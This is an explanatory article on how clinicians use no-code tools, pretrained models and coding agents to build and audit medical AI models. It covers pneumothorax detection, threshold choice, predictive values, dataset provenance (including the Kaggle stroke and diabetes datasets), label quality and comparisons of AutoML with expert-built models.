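# How clinicians without machine-learning training build and audit medical AI models

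## What it means for a clinician to build or audit a model

A medical AI model is a program that gets its behaviour from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. To make one that recognises a collapsed lung, a team collects thousands of chest X-rays, labels each one as showing a collapsed lung or not, and has a computer adjust the program until its output matches the labels. Hospitals use such models to flag urgent scans, estimate a patient's risk of disease and outline organs and tumours.

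Building a medical AI model used to require people who could write software. Clinicians brought the question and often the images, and engineers did most of the other work. Three kinds of tool now let a doctor or nurse who has never studied machine learning produce a working model. A no-code tool trains a model through a graphical interface and makes the technical choices automatically. A pretrained model has already been trained on large general or medical datasets, so the user only has to adapt it to a narrower task. A coding agent is a language model (a program trained on text, like the ones behind ChatGPT) that writes, runs and revises code on its own to reach a goal described in ordinary words.

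An audit is a structured check of whether a model is accurate, safe and fair for a stated use and patient group. Auditing requires different knowledge from building a model, and the new tools provide less of it.

### The life of a pneumothorax model

A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung caused by air getting between the lung and the chest wall. It often shows on a chest X-ray, and it can become fatal if nobody notices it in time. A model that detects it could move those X-rays to the top of a radiologist's queue.

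According to *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues, 2026), clinicians traditionally specify the problem, and engineers decide how to prepare the data and how to design, train and evaluate the model. The engineering may take several people. In *An artificial intelligence life cycle*, a senior data scientist designs the project, a machine-learning scientist develops the model and an engineer deploys it. The clinician remains as an adviser. In *Artificial intelligence research in radiation oncology*, this means verifying the data, reviewing the model's outputs and helping to work out why it underperforms. Clinicians can now do most of these steps themselves, though some much more easily than others.

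| Step | Who traditionally did it | What lets a clinician do it now |
|---|---|---|
| Define the use | Clinician, with a data scientist | Coding agent that questions the request and writes a specification |
| Gather images | Clinicians and data scientists | Public datasets, already collected |
| Label images | Radiologists | Public labels; models that propose labels for a clinician to check |
| Split the images | Data scientist | No-code tool or coding agent |
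| Train | Machine-learning scientist | No-code tool, pretrained model or coding agent |
| Choose a threshold | Machine-learning scientist, ideally with clinicians | Coding agent; some no-code tools |
| Test | Machine-learning scientist, ideally also a separate team | No-code tool for a first test; often a coding agent for outside data |
| Deploy | Engineer and hospital IT staff | Coding agent for the connecting software |
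| Monitor | Engineer and hospital staff | Coding agent for the software; people still have to check the results |

The intended use comes first because it determines what counts as a good model. *Automated detection of moderate and large pneumothorax on frontal chest X-rays* (Taylor, Mielke and Mongan, 2018) aimed to move emergencies up the queue, so it targeted only moderate and large pneumothoraces. A doctor checking for damage after placing a central line (a tube into a large vein) also needs to find small ones, which is harder. *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* tested a program on X-rays of patients lying on their backs. The program found 97.4% of pneumothoraces deeper than 35 millimetres but only 44.9% of the smaller ones. It could therefore be suitable for prioritising emergencies but miss too many small pneumothoraces for checks after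 central line placement.

The clinician next needs images and their labels. A label is the answer the model learns to reproduce, so systematic mistakes in the labels become mistakes in the model. Taylor and colleagues had radiologists label 13,292 X-rays by eye, 3,107 of them with a pneumothorax. A clinician today can download a public collection such as the US National Institutes of Health's ChestX-ray14, which holds 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients, but someone still has to check where the labels came from. In *Democratizing Artificial Intelligence Imaging Analysis With Automated Machine Learning*, a tutorial for clinicians, Thirunavukarasu (2023) advises relabelling the images if the original labellers lacked the skill or had no procedure for settling disagreements.

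The builder then divides the images into a training set, from which the model learns; a validation set, used to choose between versions of the model; and a test set, kept aside for one final measurement. Zhao and colleagues, who had a coding agent build a pneumothorax model from ChestX-ray14, gave the agent 86,524 images for training and validation and withheld 25,596 until the end. All of a patient's images should go into the same set. ChestX-ray14 has more than three X-rays per person on average, and if one person's X-rays are in both the training and test sets, the test partly measures whether the model remembers them. This is one form of data leakage, in which information reaches the model during development that it would not have in real use. No-code tools can split the images automatically, but Thirunavukarasu recommends doing it by hand because an automatic split may not show which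 images went into which set.

Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) warn in the *TRIPOD+AI statement*, a reporting guideline for prediction models, that "validation data" can mean either the data used to tune a model or the data used to evaluate it. A clinician who reads that a model "performed well in validation" should find out which data was meant.

To train a model, the computer scores an image, compares the score with the label, changes the model's internal numbers slightly to shrink the error, and repeats this many thousands of times. The skill lies in choices such as the model's structure and how long to train it. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* (Wong, O'Byrne and colleagues, 2024) explains that experts make these choices by hand, whereas a code-free tool makes them without showing them to the user. A coding agent works more like an expert,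 but faster. The agent in the Zhao study changed one thing at a time, retrained the model, and kept the change only if the validation score rose.

### Choosing a threshold

A trained model gives each X-ray a probability of disease, say 0.3. A hospital needs a yes or a no, so someone must choose a threshold above which the model flags the X-ray. The threshold determines the model's sensitivity, which is the share of diseased patients it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of healthy patients it doesn't flag. Lowering the threshold catches more collapsed lungs but also causes more false alarms, so changing it can't improve both measures.

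In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) argue against letting software find the "best" threshold, for example the one with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. Maximising that sum treats the two as equally important, which in medicine they almost never are. The choice should depend on how much each kind of error harms the patient, and a threshold expresses that trade-off as a ratio. Someone who acts at a probability of *t* accepts up to (1 − *t*)/*t* false positives for every true positive, or nine at a threshold of 10%. Reasonable doctors disagree about the right threshold, and more data would not settle the disagreement. In the paper's example, a model helps surgeons decide between conservative and advanced surgery for an ovarian tumour. Clinicians from different countries proposed thresholds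 from 5% to 40%, which means accepting up to nineteen false positives per true positive at the low end and one and a half at the high end.

A clinician who builds a model with a coding agent also needs to read what the agent writes closely. The coding agent in the Zhao study wrote a user guide for its pneumothorax model. The guide gives a default threshold that favours specificity, with a sensitivity of about 60% and a specificity of 84%, so the model misses about four in ten cases. But the guide, as printed, also states that a missed pneumothorax is more harmful than a false positive, which is a reason to choose a threshold that favours sensitivity. To spot this contradiction, a clinician needs to know what sensitivity and specificity mean.

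### Testing, and why prevalence matters

A clinician at the bedside usually wants to know how likely it is that a flagged patient has the disease, such as a pneumothorax. Sensitivity and specificity alone don't answer this. The positive predictive value does, because it is the share of flagged patients who have the disease. It depends heavily on prevalence, which is how common the disease is among the patients the model is used on. Suppose a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity is run on 1,000 patients.

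| | Prevalence 50% | Prevalence 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a pneumothorax | 500 | 20 |
| True alarms (90% of them) | 450 | 18 |
| Patients without one | 500 | 980 |
| False alarms (10% of them) | 50 | 98 |
| Positive predictive value | 450 of 500, or 90% | 18 of 116, or about 16% |

The model is the same in both columns. At 2% prevalence, a tenth of the healthy patients outnumber all the sick ones.

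Real wards look more like the right-hand column. In *Evaluation of the clinical performance of an AI-based application*, Niehoff, Kalaitzidis and colleagues (2023) ran a commercial program on the X-rays of 499 consecutive patients, ten of whom had a pneumothorax. The program found seven and raised 23 false alarms. Its positive predictive value was 23% and its specificity was 95%. Test sets often have a higher prevalence, closer to the left-hand column. In *Evaluating AI Models for Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs*, Chetla, Patel and colleagues (2025) deliberately used 1,000 X-rays with a pneumothorax and 1,000 without, and noted that this does not reflect real prevalence. One of the models they tested, Google's since-superseded Gemini 2.5 Pro, found 879 cases and raised 725 false alarms, so 55% of its flags were right. With the same error rates at 2% prevalence, about 2% would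 be right.

When a condition is rare, even a poor model can have a high negative predictive value, which is the share of unflagged patients who don't have the condition. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a systematic review, cites a value of 99.7% for pneumothorax in one emergency department. Only 4 of the 346 X-rays there showed a pneumothorax, and the AI missed one of them. A program that never flagged anybody would have scored 98.8%.

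Some measures do not depend on a threshold. The AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random diseased patient above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Builders quote it most readily, but although it measures ranking well, it measures nothing else. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every probability by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, even though a woman almost certain to have cancer would then be given a risk below 1%. Checking calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed event rates, would reveal this error. In a well-calibrated model, about 20 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% should turn out to have the disease.

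A model that draws outlines, for instance around the collapsed part of a lung, needs a different measure. The Dice score is twice the area that the predicted and reference outlines share, divided by the sum of their two areas. If a radiologist's outline covers 80 pixels, the model's covers 120 and they share 70, the score is 140/200, or 0.7. The score ranges from 0 to 1 and is the most widely used overlap measure in medical imaging, according to *Computer-Assisted Analysis of Biomedical Images* (2021).

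All these numbers describe the patients in the test set. External validation means testing the finished model on patients from a place or time not used in building it. Zhao and colleagues, for example, tested their model on 1,196 X-rays from Nagoya and 6,490 from Aachen. Thirunavukarasu would prefer a separate team to do this, and notes that some no-code platforms make it harder for clinicians by accepting only one image at a time or charging to export a model.

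A model that passes still has to be connected to the hospital's image system, and somebody has to keep monitoring it because scanners, patients and habits change. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum's draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026) lists monitoring, real-world evaluation and retirement ("sunsetting") as stages after deployment. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* describes the process as a loop, in which the team may have to collect and label data again if the model fails external validation.

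### Four things called democratisation

People who promote these tools often say that they democratise AI, a term with several meanings. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, distinguish between democratising AI's use, development, profits and governance. They argue that wider access is not good in itself, since it can bring harm as well as benefit. In medicine, Rubeis, Dubbala and Metzler (2022), in *"Democratizing" artificial intelligence in medicine and healthcare*, found four clusters of meaning across 35 articles, from empowering patients to public control of the technology. One cluster groups developers, evaluators and users of AI together.

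For clinicians, it helps to distinguish between having access to data and being able to train a model, build an application around one, or judge one. Access to data means being able to obtain suitable X-rays, for example, with labels and permission to use them. Training a model means turning those X-rays into a program that scores new ones. Building an application doesn't require training anything; a doctor might use an existing language model to make a tool that drafts discharge letters. Many do this by vibe coding, which means having an AI write the software from a plain-language description, often without reading the resulting code. Judging a model means knowing what to ask about a result such as an AUROC of 0.95.

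A person can have any of these without the others. *From code to care in hours*, an article on hospital software, describes the "builder" role as becoming a commodity now that language models can produce whole applications from a description. Judgement has not become a commodity in the same way. A coding agent can calculate every measure in this section in seconds, but someone must still decide whether the test patients are similar to the patients on the ward.

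### Should clinicians build?

One argument for having clinicians build models is that they already know which problems waste time or harm patients, where in the working day an alert would help, and what a disease is easily mistaken for. Usually they have to convey this knowledge to engineers in meetings, and Zhao and colleagues argue that some of it gets lost. In their study, a clinician suspected that a pneumothorax model might be reacting to chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat the condition, and asked the agent to correct for this. Zhao and colleagues also expect clinicians to raise problems that would otherwise go unnoticed.

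However, a clinician may not know which errors to look for. In *The VIBE-HI framework*, a proposal for governing vibe coding in healthcare, Alqheedan and Alzughaibi (2026) use "comprehension abdication" to describe the danger that the person who deploys a tool cannot explain it, predict how it will fail or reliably repair it. In a conventional project, an engineer reviews the code and is responsible for it. A clinician working alone has no such colleague, but their professional authority may still lead others to trust the result.

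I think much of the disagreement turns on what kind of error is at stake.

Clinicians are well placed to catch errors that come from medicine, such as a model's reliance on a chest drain. Other errors come from how the data were assembled. A model may rely on the make of scanner or a hospital's annotation habits. This is called shortcut learning, where a model uses a feature that accompanies the disease in the data but is not the disease. Zhao and colleagues concede that even experienced clinicians can find such patterns hard to detect. A radiologist who easily spots a chest drain may not think to ask whether the same patient's X-rays were in both the training set and the test set.

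## Shared clinical datasets: access, labels and origin

Few clinicians have thousands of labelled cases of their own, so many who train a model start from a shared dataset, a collection of patient records or images that someone else assembled and put online. A shared dataset should include both data and documentation. The data are either a table with a row for each patient or visit, or a folder of images with a list of labels. The documentation describes the data's provenance, meaning who collected them, where, when, why and how. A no-code tool or coding agent can train a model from the data alone, so a clinician can finish a model without reading the documentation or noticing that there is none.

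### MIMIC-IV and credentialed access

The best-known shared hospital dataset is MIMIC-IV (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care). It holds the records of 364,627 people who came to the emergency department or an intensive care unit at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2008 and 2022. *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024), the dataset's documentation, describes tables of laboratory results, prescriptions and billing codes. For 94,458 intensive care stays, the dataset also includes the measurements and fluids that staff charted at the bedside.

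According to the documentation, the curators protected patients by removing names and shifting each person's dates by a random amount into the years 2100 to 2200. One patient's blood tests taken four hours apart remain four hours apart in the data, but two patients admitted in "2130" may have arrived years apart. The data gives the real date only as a three-year band for each patient, so a builder can only roughly separate older cases for training from newer ones for testing. The curators also chose not to clean the data, and impossible values remain. Linking the records to MIMIC-CXR, a companion set of chest X-rays, narrows the group to emergency patients from 2011 to 2016, who may differ from the rest.

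MIMIC-IV is available for free on PhysioNet, a repository run by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), but applicants must first take an online course in research ethics and data privacy. PhysioNet's *CITI Course Instructions* explain how people outside MIT can register as affiliates to avoid a fee, and remind them to upload the full training report instead of the certificate. According to MIT, students must also name their supervisor as a reference, and approval may take several business days. It may now take much longer, because PhysioNet's *Latest News* (2026) warned in June 2026 of significant delays after staffing changes. Since July 2025, PhysioNet has also blocked certain datasets for users in China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela to comply with a US rule on bulk personal data. A demonstration version with 100 patients shows what the tables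 look like and, according to InterHop, needs no registration.

Once approved, the applicant signs a data use agreement, promising PhysioNet not to try to identify anyone, not to share the data, and to use them only for lawful scientific research. Anyone who publishes results must also publish the code. The curators ask users to treat models trained on MIMIC as sensitive too, and to share them only on PhysioNet under the same agreement, not on a public website.

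The ban on sharing matters more now that coding agents do much of the analysis. An agent that opens a file usually sends what it reads to the company running the language model. PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) points out that the agreement prohibits this, and strongly recommends running a language model on the researcher's own machine. It requires anyone who uses a cloud service anyway to verify that the service doesn't keep the data, train on them or let people review them, and it forbids using a service whose practices are unclear. PhysioNet endorses no provider, and cautions that a promise of "zero data retention" may not be enough, because a service can still log or cache what it receives. Since the notice restates a ban and then describes something like an exception, a careful clinician would keep to a local model.

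This also affects tools designed to make MIMIC easier to use. Extracting data from it normally requires SQL, a language for querying tables. Al Attrach, Moreira and Fani (2025) built M3, which lets researchers ask questions of MIMIC-IV in plain English, and tested it on a hundred questions from an existing benchmark. M3 helps clinicians who don't know SQL, but a language model still processes the question and the results, so the user has to know where that model runs. Clinicians can also show a coding agent only the column names or the 100-patient demonstration, then run its code on the real records without passing the output back.

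### Open upload sites

Kaggle is a Google-owned website where anyone can upload a dataset and anyone with an account can download one within minutes. It hosts more than 550,000 datasets and has 28 million users, according to The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets*. Kaggle relies on uploaders to describe where their data came from, and gives rankings and badges to those whose datasets become popular.

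A dataset that is easy to access can also be well documented. Daskivich, Gandhi and Ogunyemi (2026) put a dataset for predicting diabetic eye disease on Dryad, an open research repository where anyone can download it. According to its description, the training and test data come from 40,631 patients with diabetes whom a large urban public health system saw between January 2015 and December 2017, and 27,223 of them are in the training set. The files come in two versions, one with the original gaps and one with the gaps filled in by estimates, so a user can see what was missing. Datasets on upload sites can also have access conditions. One on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, requires the same training certificate as PhysioNet. A clinician therefore has to judge the dataset itself, whatever site it is on.

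### How labels are made

Cabitza (2026) points out that the usual way of training a model assumes that correct and objective labels exist. In practice, somebody has to produce the labels, and each labelling method brings its own kind of error.

The most direct way to label a dataset is to have experts examine every case, as the radiologists in the Taylor study did. This is slow and expensive. Experts disagree about faint or borderline findings, and if only one person labels the images, the model learns that person's habits. Experts also can't label what the image doesn't show. A small pneumothorax obvious on a CT scan may be invisible on an X-ray, and the patient is then labeled healthy.

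ChestX-ray14 was too large for this, so the National Institutes of Health (NIH) team wrote software that searched the radiologists' reports for 14 findings. Such software has to handle phrases like "no pneumothorax" and "pneumothorax cannot be excluded". Even when the software interprets a report correctly, the label can be wrong, because radiologists write reports to answer a colleague's question. A radiologist checking the position of a tube may not mention a finding that everybody on the ward already knows about.

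The NIH estimated that more than 90% of the labels were correct, but positive labels for a rare finding can be wrong much more often than that suggests. Suppose software reads 1,000 reports, 50 of which describe a pneumothorax, and gets 4% of each group wrong. It correctly labels 48 of the 50, but it also labels 38 of the other 950 as having a pneumothorax. Overall it is 96% accurate, yet 38 of its 86 positive labels, or 44%, are wrong. A model's positive predictive value is lower for rare diseases for the same reason.

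Billing codes are a third source. The diagnoses table in MIMIC-IV comes from hospital billing, so a condition that didn't affect payment may have no code. A code also covers a whole hospital stay without showing when the illness began, so a builder can easily train a model that predicts sepsis from an antibiotic doctors gave because they had already diagnosed the sepsis.

Some datasets take their labels from what patients report about themselves. *Artificial Intelligence Algorithms for Early Detection and Risk Stratification*, a review of diabetes models, examined eight studies in detail. The one with the highest AUROC, 0.96 on its own data and 0.90 on outside data, used self-reported diabetes as its label. Its model was therefore good at predicting who would report having diabetes, which is different from detecting diabetes early, since many people with early diabetes don't know they have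 it.

Even with accurate labels, a model can learn the wrong distinction if its healthy and diseased scans come from different groups of people. IEEE Spectrum described a review of 62 studies of COVID-19 imaging models, 16 of which had taken their healthy scans from a collection of children's lungs without mentioning it. Those models would have learned to tell children from adults even if every label was correct.

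### The stroke and diabetes datasets on Kaggle

Alexander Gibson, a doctoral student at Queensland University of Technology (QUT), was looking for data that people had used to build clinical prediction models. He found two popular Kaggle datasets, one on stroke and one on diabetes, but could not work out where either had come from. In *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, Gibson, White and colleagues (2026) then checked both against nine provenance items from TRIPOD+AI, the reporting guideline by Collins and colleagues. The datasets came with almost no detail, and nothing on when, where, why or how the data were collected. Both scored zero out of nine, according to QUT (2026), and the researchers could not establish that the patients were real.

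It found 125 published prediction-model studies based on these two files. There was evidence that three of the models had been used in clinical practice, a medical device patent cited one, and 86 review articles cited the models. The Medical Republic adds that the studies came from 32 countries and that 11 more models had become computer or phone tools, of which two, both stroke risk calculators, were still online. Practical recommendations appeared in 67% of the stroke papers and 80% of the diabetes papers.

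The evidence of clinical use comes at least partly from the papers' own statements. Retraction Watch, a news site that covers withdrawn research, gives examples in *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes*. One paper said a hospital in Indonesia would use its model, another said its model had diagnosed a stroke, and a third said the researchers were deploying theirs in a local heart clinic. These statements don't show how many patients a model was used on, or whether it changed anyone's treatment.

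A quick look at the files would have raised doubts. They contained thousands of duplicated patient records and very few missing values. Real records have gaps, because doctors order a test only when they need it, some patients are too ill to be weighed, and staff forget to write things down. Two real patients may share an age and a sex, but they will seldom also share the same blood sugar and body mass index. (Duplicates can also cause data leakage.)

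Several papers named a source for the stroke data, but they gave different sources for the same file. Two mentioned clinics in Bangladesh, another the World Health Organization, and another health records from the consultancy McKinsey.

Many researchers seem to have taken the datasets' popularity as proof of quality. In *Unlocking stroke prediction*, Sahriar, Mauya and colleagues state that their study needed no ethical approval because the Kaggle stroke data are "a well-known secondary dataset". Their data availability statement links to the stroke dataset but calls it a diabetes dataset. When Gibson's team raised concerns about another paper on PubPeer, a site for commenting on published research, one of its authors replied by listing 25 other articles that had used the same data. The journal later retracted the paper. Review articles spread the problem further. *The most efficient machine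 learning algorithms in stroke prediction*, a systematic review, includes ten studies that used Kaggle data and three that used electronic health records. Someone who reads only the review has little reason to trace the evidence back to the original files.

A paper in *Scientific Reports* described a model meant to detect strokes from people's faces in real time. One of its two training datasets was a Kaggle folder named "droopy", whose uploader said it held 1,024 images of different patients. Gibson and his supervisor, the statistician Adrian Barnett, ran reverse image searches and found that many of the pictures showed Bell's palsy, a facial paralysis not caused by stroke. Others showed children or the actors Sylvester Stallone, George Clooney and Angelina Jolie.

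Kaggle responded that synthetic data are "entirely legitimate" on its platform and are meant for benchmarking and development, not as evidence for medical decisions. It said the stroke and diabetes tables broke none of its terms, and it rejected Barnett's complaint that the face images were scientifically worthless. Barnett then matched four of the photographs, several of them apparently of a child, to an old paper in the *Journal of the Canadian Dental Association*. The journal complained, and by July 2026 Kaggle had removed the folder on copyright grounds, as Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* reported. The page now shows an error message with no explanation, so people who had already downloaded the images can't learn from it why they were removed.

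*Scientific Reports* retracted the face paper on 29 June. By 10 July, QUT had counted seven retractions among papers that had used the stroke and diabetes tables. The stroke table stayed online and people kept using it. That month, a new preprint defended its choice of data by noting that more than 100 papers had used them, a number it took from Gibson's study.

It is not yet known how common such datasets are. Gibson's team picked these two because they looked suspicious, so the study can't be used to estimate a rate, and Barnett now plans to audit 100 Kaggle datasets to find one. Other parts of the field document their data much better. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence for Sepsis Prediction in Emergency Departments* reviewed 36 studies and found that nearly all reported their data sources, dates, settings and eligibility criteria.

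### Genuine data, formulaic papers

Data from a reliable source can also be used for poor research. The US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) combines interviews, physical examinations and laboratory tests, and anyone can download the results. Researchers published 2,535 papers using it in 2022 and 5,182 in 2024. Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles*, describe a common approach of testing whether one factor is associated with one disease. Most diseases have many causes, so a single factor explains little. This approach also produces too many false positives if researchers don't correct for the number of tests. Someone who tests 200 unrelated factors against a disease at the usual 5% level should expect about ten "significant" results by chance, and a coding agent can run all 200 tests in minutes.

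*Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* counted NHANES papers that studied the same factor and outcome as another paper. It found 411, and the yearly number rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024. Three factor-outcome pairs had six papers each. The 198 papers were only about 4% of that year's NHANES papers, so this kind of repetition accounts for little of the growth in NHANES papers.

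Clinicians probably write some of these papers. In *Drastic changes in collaboration networks and publication patterns*, Maupin, Suchak and colleagues found that the number of papers using CDC WONDER, a US government collection of health statistics, rose from 88 in 2021 to 1,223 in 2025. They suspect part of the demand comes from junior doctors who need publications to compete for training posts. All 40 papers in a random sample used the same statistical method and software, and their limitations sections were almost identical although the author lists were completely different. The study looks at trends, and Maupin and colleagues accept that some of the papers may be honest collaborations.

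Popular datasets can also narrow what people study. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* reviewed 169 AI studies of kidney disease and found that 60 had used the same public file of 400 cases, or a copy of it. All 60 sorted people by whether they already had the disease rather than predicting future disease.

Good documentation doesn't prevent misuse either. Wolsink (2026), in *Our dataset does not contain EEG data*, describes three papers that report testing lie-detection models on recordings of the brain's electrical activity from Wolsink's open dataset, which contains none. Retraction Watch's *When open data are misused* (2026) reports a similar case. The psychologist Dorothy Bishop was asked to review a manuscript based on brain scans she had published, and its description of them didn't match what her team had done.

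Sharing hospital data is still worthwhile despite these problems. In the late 1970s, researchers began collecting heart recordings from Boston's Beth Israel Hospital and carefully annotating them. The resulting MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database became the standard test for software that detects abnormal heart rhythms. According to MIT Jameel Clinic's *PhysioNet at 25*, researchers, regulators and manufacturers all adopted it. Without a shared test, each manufacturer could test its device on recordings it chose, and nobody could compare two devices fairly. PhysioNet grew out of that database and now hosts more than 400 datasets, some of which are used for teaching at datathons, where clinicians and engineers analyse data together. The pneumothorax model in the Zhao study also depended on open data.

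### A provenance check in an hour

A clinician can find most of the problems described above before training a model, starting with half an hour reading the dataset's documentation. The questions below follow the parts of TRIPOD+AI on data, participants and outcomes, with answers for MIMIC-IV as an example.

| Question | Answer for MIMIC-IV | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Who collected the data, and where? | Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, Boston | No named institution or contact |
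| When? | 2008 to 2022, in three-year bands | No dates |
| Why and how? | Routine care, exported from two hospital record systems | No account of the method |
| Which patients are included? | Emergency and intensive care patients, without newborns | "Patients", with no setting or criteria |
| Where do the labels come from? | Billing codes for diagnoses; hospital and state records for deaths | A label column that nobody explains |
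| Who approved the release? | The hospital's ethics board, with a signed agreement for each user | No mention of ethics or consent |

The answers should come from the people who collected the data. A later paper that used the dataset is not a good enough source, as the conflicting accounts of the stroke data show.

The next fifteen minutes go on the file itself, and a spreadsheet is enough for a small one. The clinician counts exact duplicate rows and the empty cells in each column, and looks for values that no living patient could have. Comparing the columns with the documentation can reveal, for example, that a brain-recording dataset contains no brain recordings. With images, it helps to open fifty at random. If they came from a public upload site, a reverse image search on a few of them can reveal stock photographs or pictures copied from a journal. Clinicians should not do this with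 images from a credentialed source, because the search sends them to a third party.

The clinician spends the last fifteen minutes checking which groups of patients are missing. Under the STANDING Together recommendations, a 2024 international consensus on diversity in health datasets, curators should document which groups a dataset contains, how they recorded characteristics such as ethnicity, and which groups may be absent or poorly represented. Users should consider how those gaps could harm patients. To check for gaps, the clinician counts the patients in each age, sex and ethnic group, then counts how many in each group have the disease. The second count is often more informative. For example, if only three of a dataset's 400 patients over 80 had a stroke, that is too few to tell whether a model works for people of that age.

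If the documentation leaves questions unanswered, the clinician can write to whoever uploaded the data. A dataset whose origin remains unclear may be fine for learning how a tool works, provided the builder discloses the uncertainty and does not use the model in patient care. *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation*, a paper from October 2026, took this approach with a public table of 1,000 records. It states that the records might be real, partly synthetic or entirely synthetic, and uses them only to compare methods.

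## No-code tools that train a model automatically

With automated machine learning (AutoML), a clinician who has found a trustworthy dataset can turn it into a model in an afternoon. The software makes the design choices that an engineer would otherwise make by trial and error. Google's Vertex AI runs on Google's servers, Apple's Create ML on a Mac, and Google's Teachable Machine in a web browser. In all three tools, the clinician sorts images into labelled groups such as "fracture" and "no fracture", loads them and clicks a button to start training.

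### From upload to finished model

By default, Vertex AI randomly assigns 80% of the images to the training set, 10% to the validation set and 10% to the test set, which Google Cloud's *About data splits for AutoML models* describes as working well in most cases. A random split often causes data leakage with medical images, because it ignores which patient each image came from. If a patient has four X-rays, there is about a one in three chance that the training set and the test set will each get at least one of them. To prevent this, the clinician can write the intended set next to each image in the file that lists them, keeping each patient's images in the same set, and then choose a manual split. Google Cloud's *Train an image classification model* lists that choice under "Advanced options", so a user who accepts the defaults may never see it.

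Transfer learning means starting from a network that has already learned to recognise something else. Teachable Machine starts from MobileNet-V2, a small network that Google trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled everyday photographs. The early layers detect edges and textures, which appear in X-rays as well as everyday photographs, and the later layers combine them into shapes and objects. A tool can therefore keep most of the network as it is and train only the last part on the clinician's images. This takes far fewer images and much less time than training from scratch. Gong, Bang and colleagues (2022), in *No-Code Platform-Based Deep-Learning Models for Prediction of Colorectal Polyp Histology*, used Create ML to train a model from a set of 3,828 bowel images in about three minutes.

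Some tools also search for a good design by training several networks that differ in architecture (the number, type and arrangement of layers) and in settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each correction changes the network's internal numbers. They score the networks on the validation set and keep the best one. They also use the validation set to decide when to stop training, because a network that trains for too long starts to memorise its training images.

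Finally, the tool runs the finished model on the test set and shows a report. Vertex AI's report gives precision (another name for positive predictive value) and recall (another name for sensitivity) at a threshold of 0.5, along with a table of how often the model confused one group with another. The user can then deploy the model. Create ML produces a file that runs on Apple devices, Teachable Machine can publish the model at a web link, and Vertex AI sets up an online service that takes an image and returns probabilities.

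The three tools leave different choices to the user.

| | Vertex AI | Create ML | Teachable Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| User chooses | Labels, split, limit on computing time, whether to stop early | Labels, number of training rounds, alterations such as flipping or blurring images | Labels, number of training rounds, batch size, learning rate |
| Tool chooses | Architecture and all other training settings | Architecture, learning rate, batch size | Architecture |
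| Hidden from the user | Final architecture, training settings, any correction for unequal groups | Architecture and some settings | Little about the network, which is MobileNet-V2 |

Hidden settings are common in commercial tools and make problems harder to trace. RSNA's *Code-free deep learning platforms for chest radiograph analysis* (2023) covers six platforms, including Google's and Apple's, none of which disclosed its architectures or settings. In *Code-Free AutoML for Binary Classification of Fractured and Non-fractured Bone Radiographs*, Bachir, Nawathey and colleagues (2026) used more than twice as many X-rays of normal bones as of fractured ones, which can bias a model towards calling everything normal. They couldn't find out whether Vertex AI had corrected for the imbalance.

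### Clinicians' models against experts' models

In 2019, Livia Faes and colleagues published an early test of whether clinicians could use such tools. Two physicians with no coding experience spent ten hours studying the basics, then trained image classifiers on five public datasets. Health Imaging's *Non-experts can create AI to classify radiology images* reports that, when tested on images from the same datasets, the models answered yes-or-no questions with sensitivities of 73% to 97% and specificities of 67% to 100%. When a model had to distinguish several conditions, sensitivity could be as low as 38%. The weakest model was trained on the National Institutes of Health chest X-rays, which had labels that software extracted from radiologists' reports.

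The models performed much worse on outside data. The best one missed about half the cases (sensitivity 49%), and nearly half its alarms were false (positive predictive value 52%). In an editorial published with the study, Tom Pollard of MIT and colleagues cautiously welcomed the work but warned that people who use machine learning without understanding it can get wrong results that would harm patients.

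Faes's team compared the physicians' models with ones that other groups had already published. *Comparing code-free deep learning models to expert-designed models for detecting retinal diseases* (Touma, Ait Hammou and colleagues, 2024) made a more direct comparison. An ophthalmology resident with no coding experience and a postdoctoral AI researcher worked with the same 1,173 videos of retinal scans, which showed either a healthy retina or one of four diseases. The resident used Google's AutoML and had results within a couple of hours. The researcher worked for 30 days without seeing the resident's results, then saw them and could use any technique to match or beat them.

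The researcher's best video model was 96.7% accurate and the resident's was 94.1% accurate, a difference of about three of the 118 test videos. The resident's model did better on the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a model ranks images of a disease above the rest and has a maximum of 1. It scored 0.984, against the researcher's 0.901 (0.910 in the paper's results table). With a single still image from each scan, their models were practically tied.

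An expert-built network beat the no-code tools more clearly in *Comparing No-Code Platforms and Deep Learning Models for Glaucoma Detection*, by Gobira, Nakayama and colleagues (2025). The task was to recognise glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve that can cause blindness, in photographs of the back of the eye. The expert-built network got one of the 140 test images wrong, Create ML six and Teachable Machine seven. However, the paper's counts for Create ML don't match its description of the test set as 70 diseased and 70 healthy images, so that model's sensitivity and specificity are uncertain. The paper also uses both "test" and "validation" for the same 140 images, and the team kept the version of the expert network with the best validation score. If that score came from those images, the expert network had an unfair advantage.

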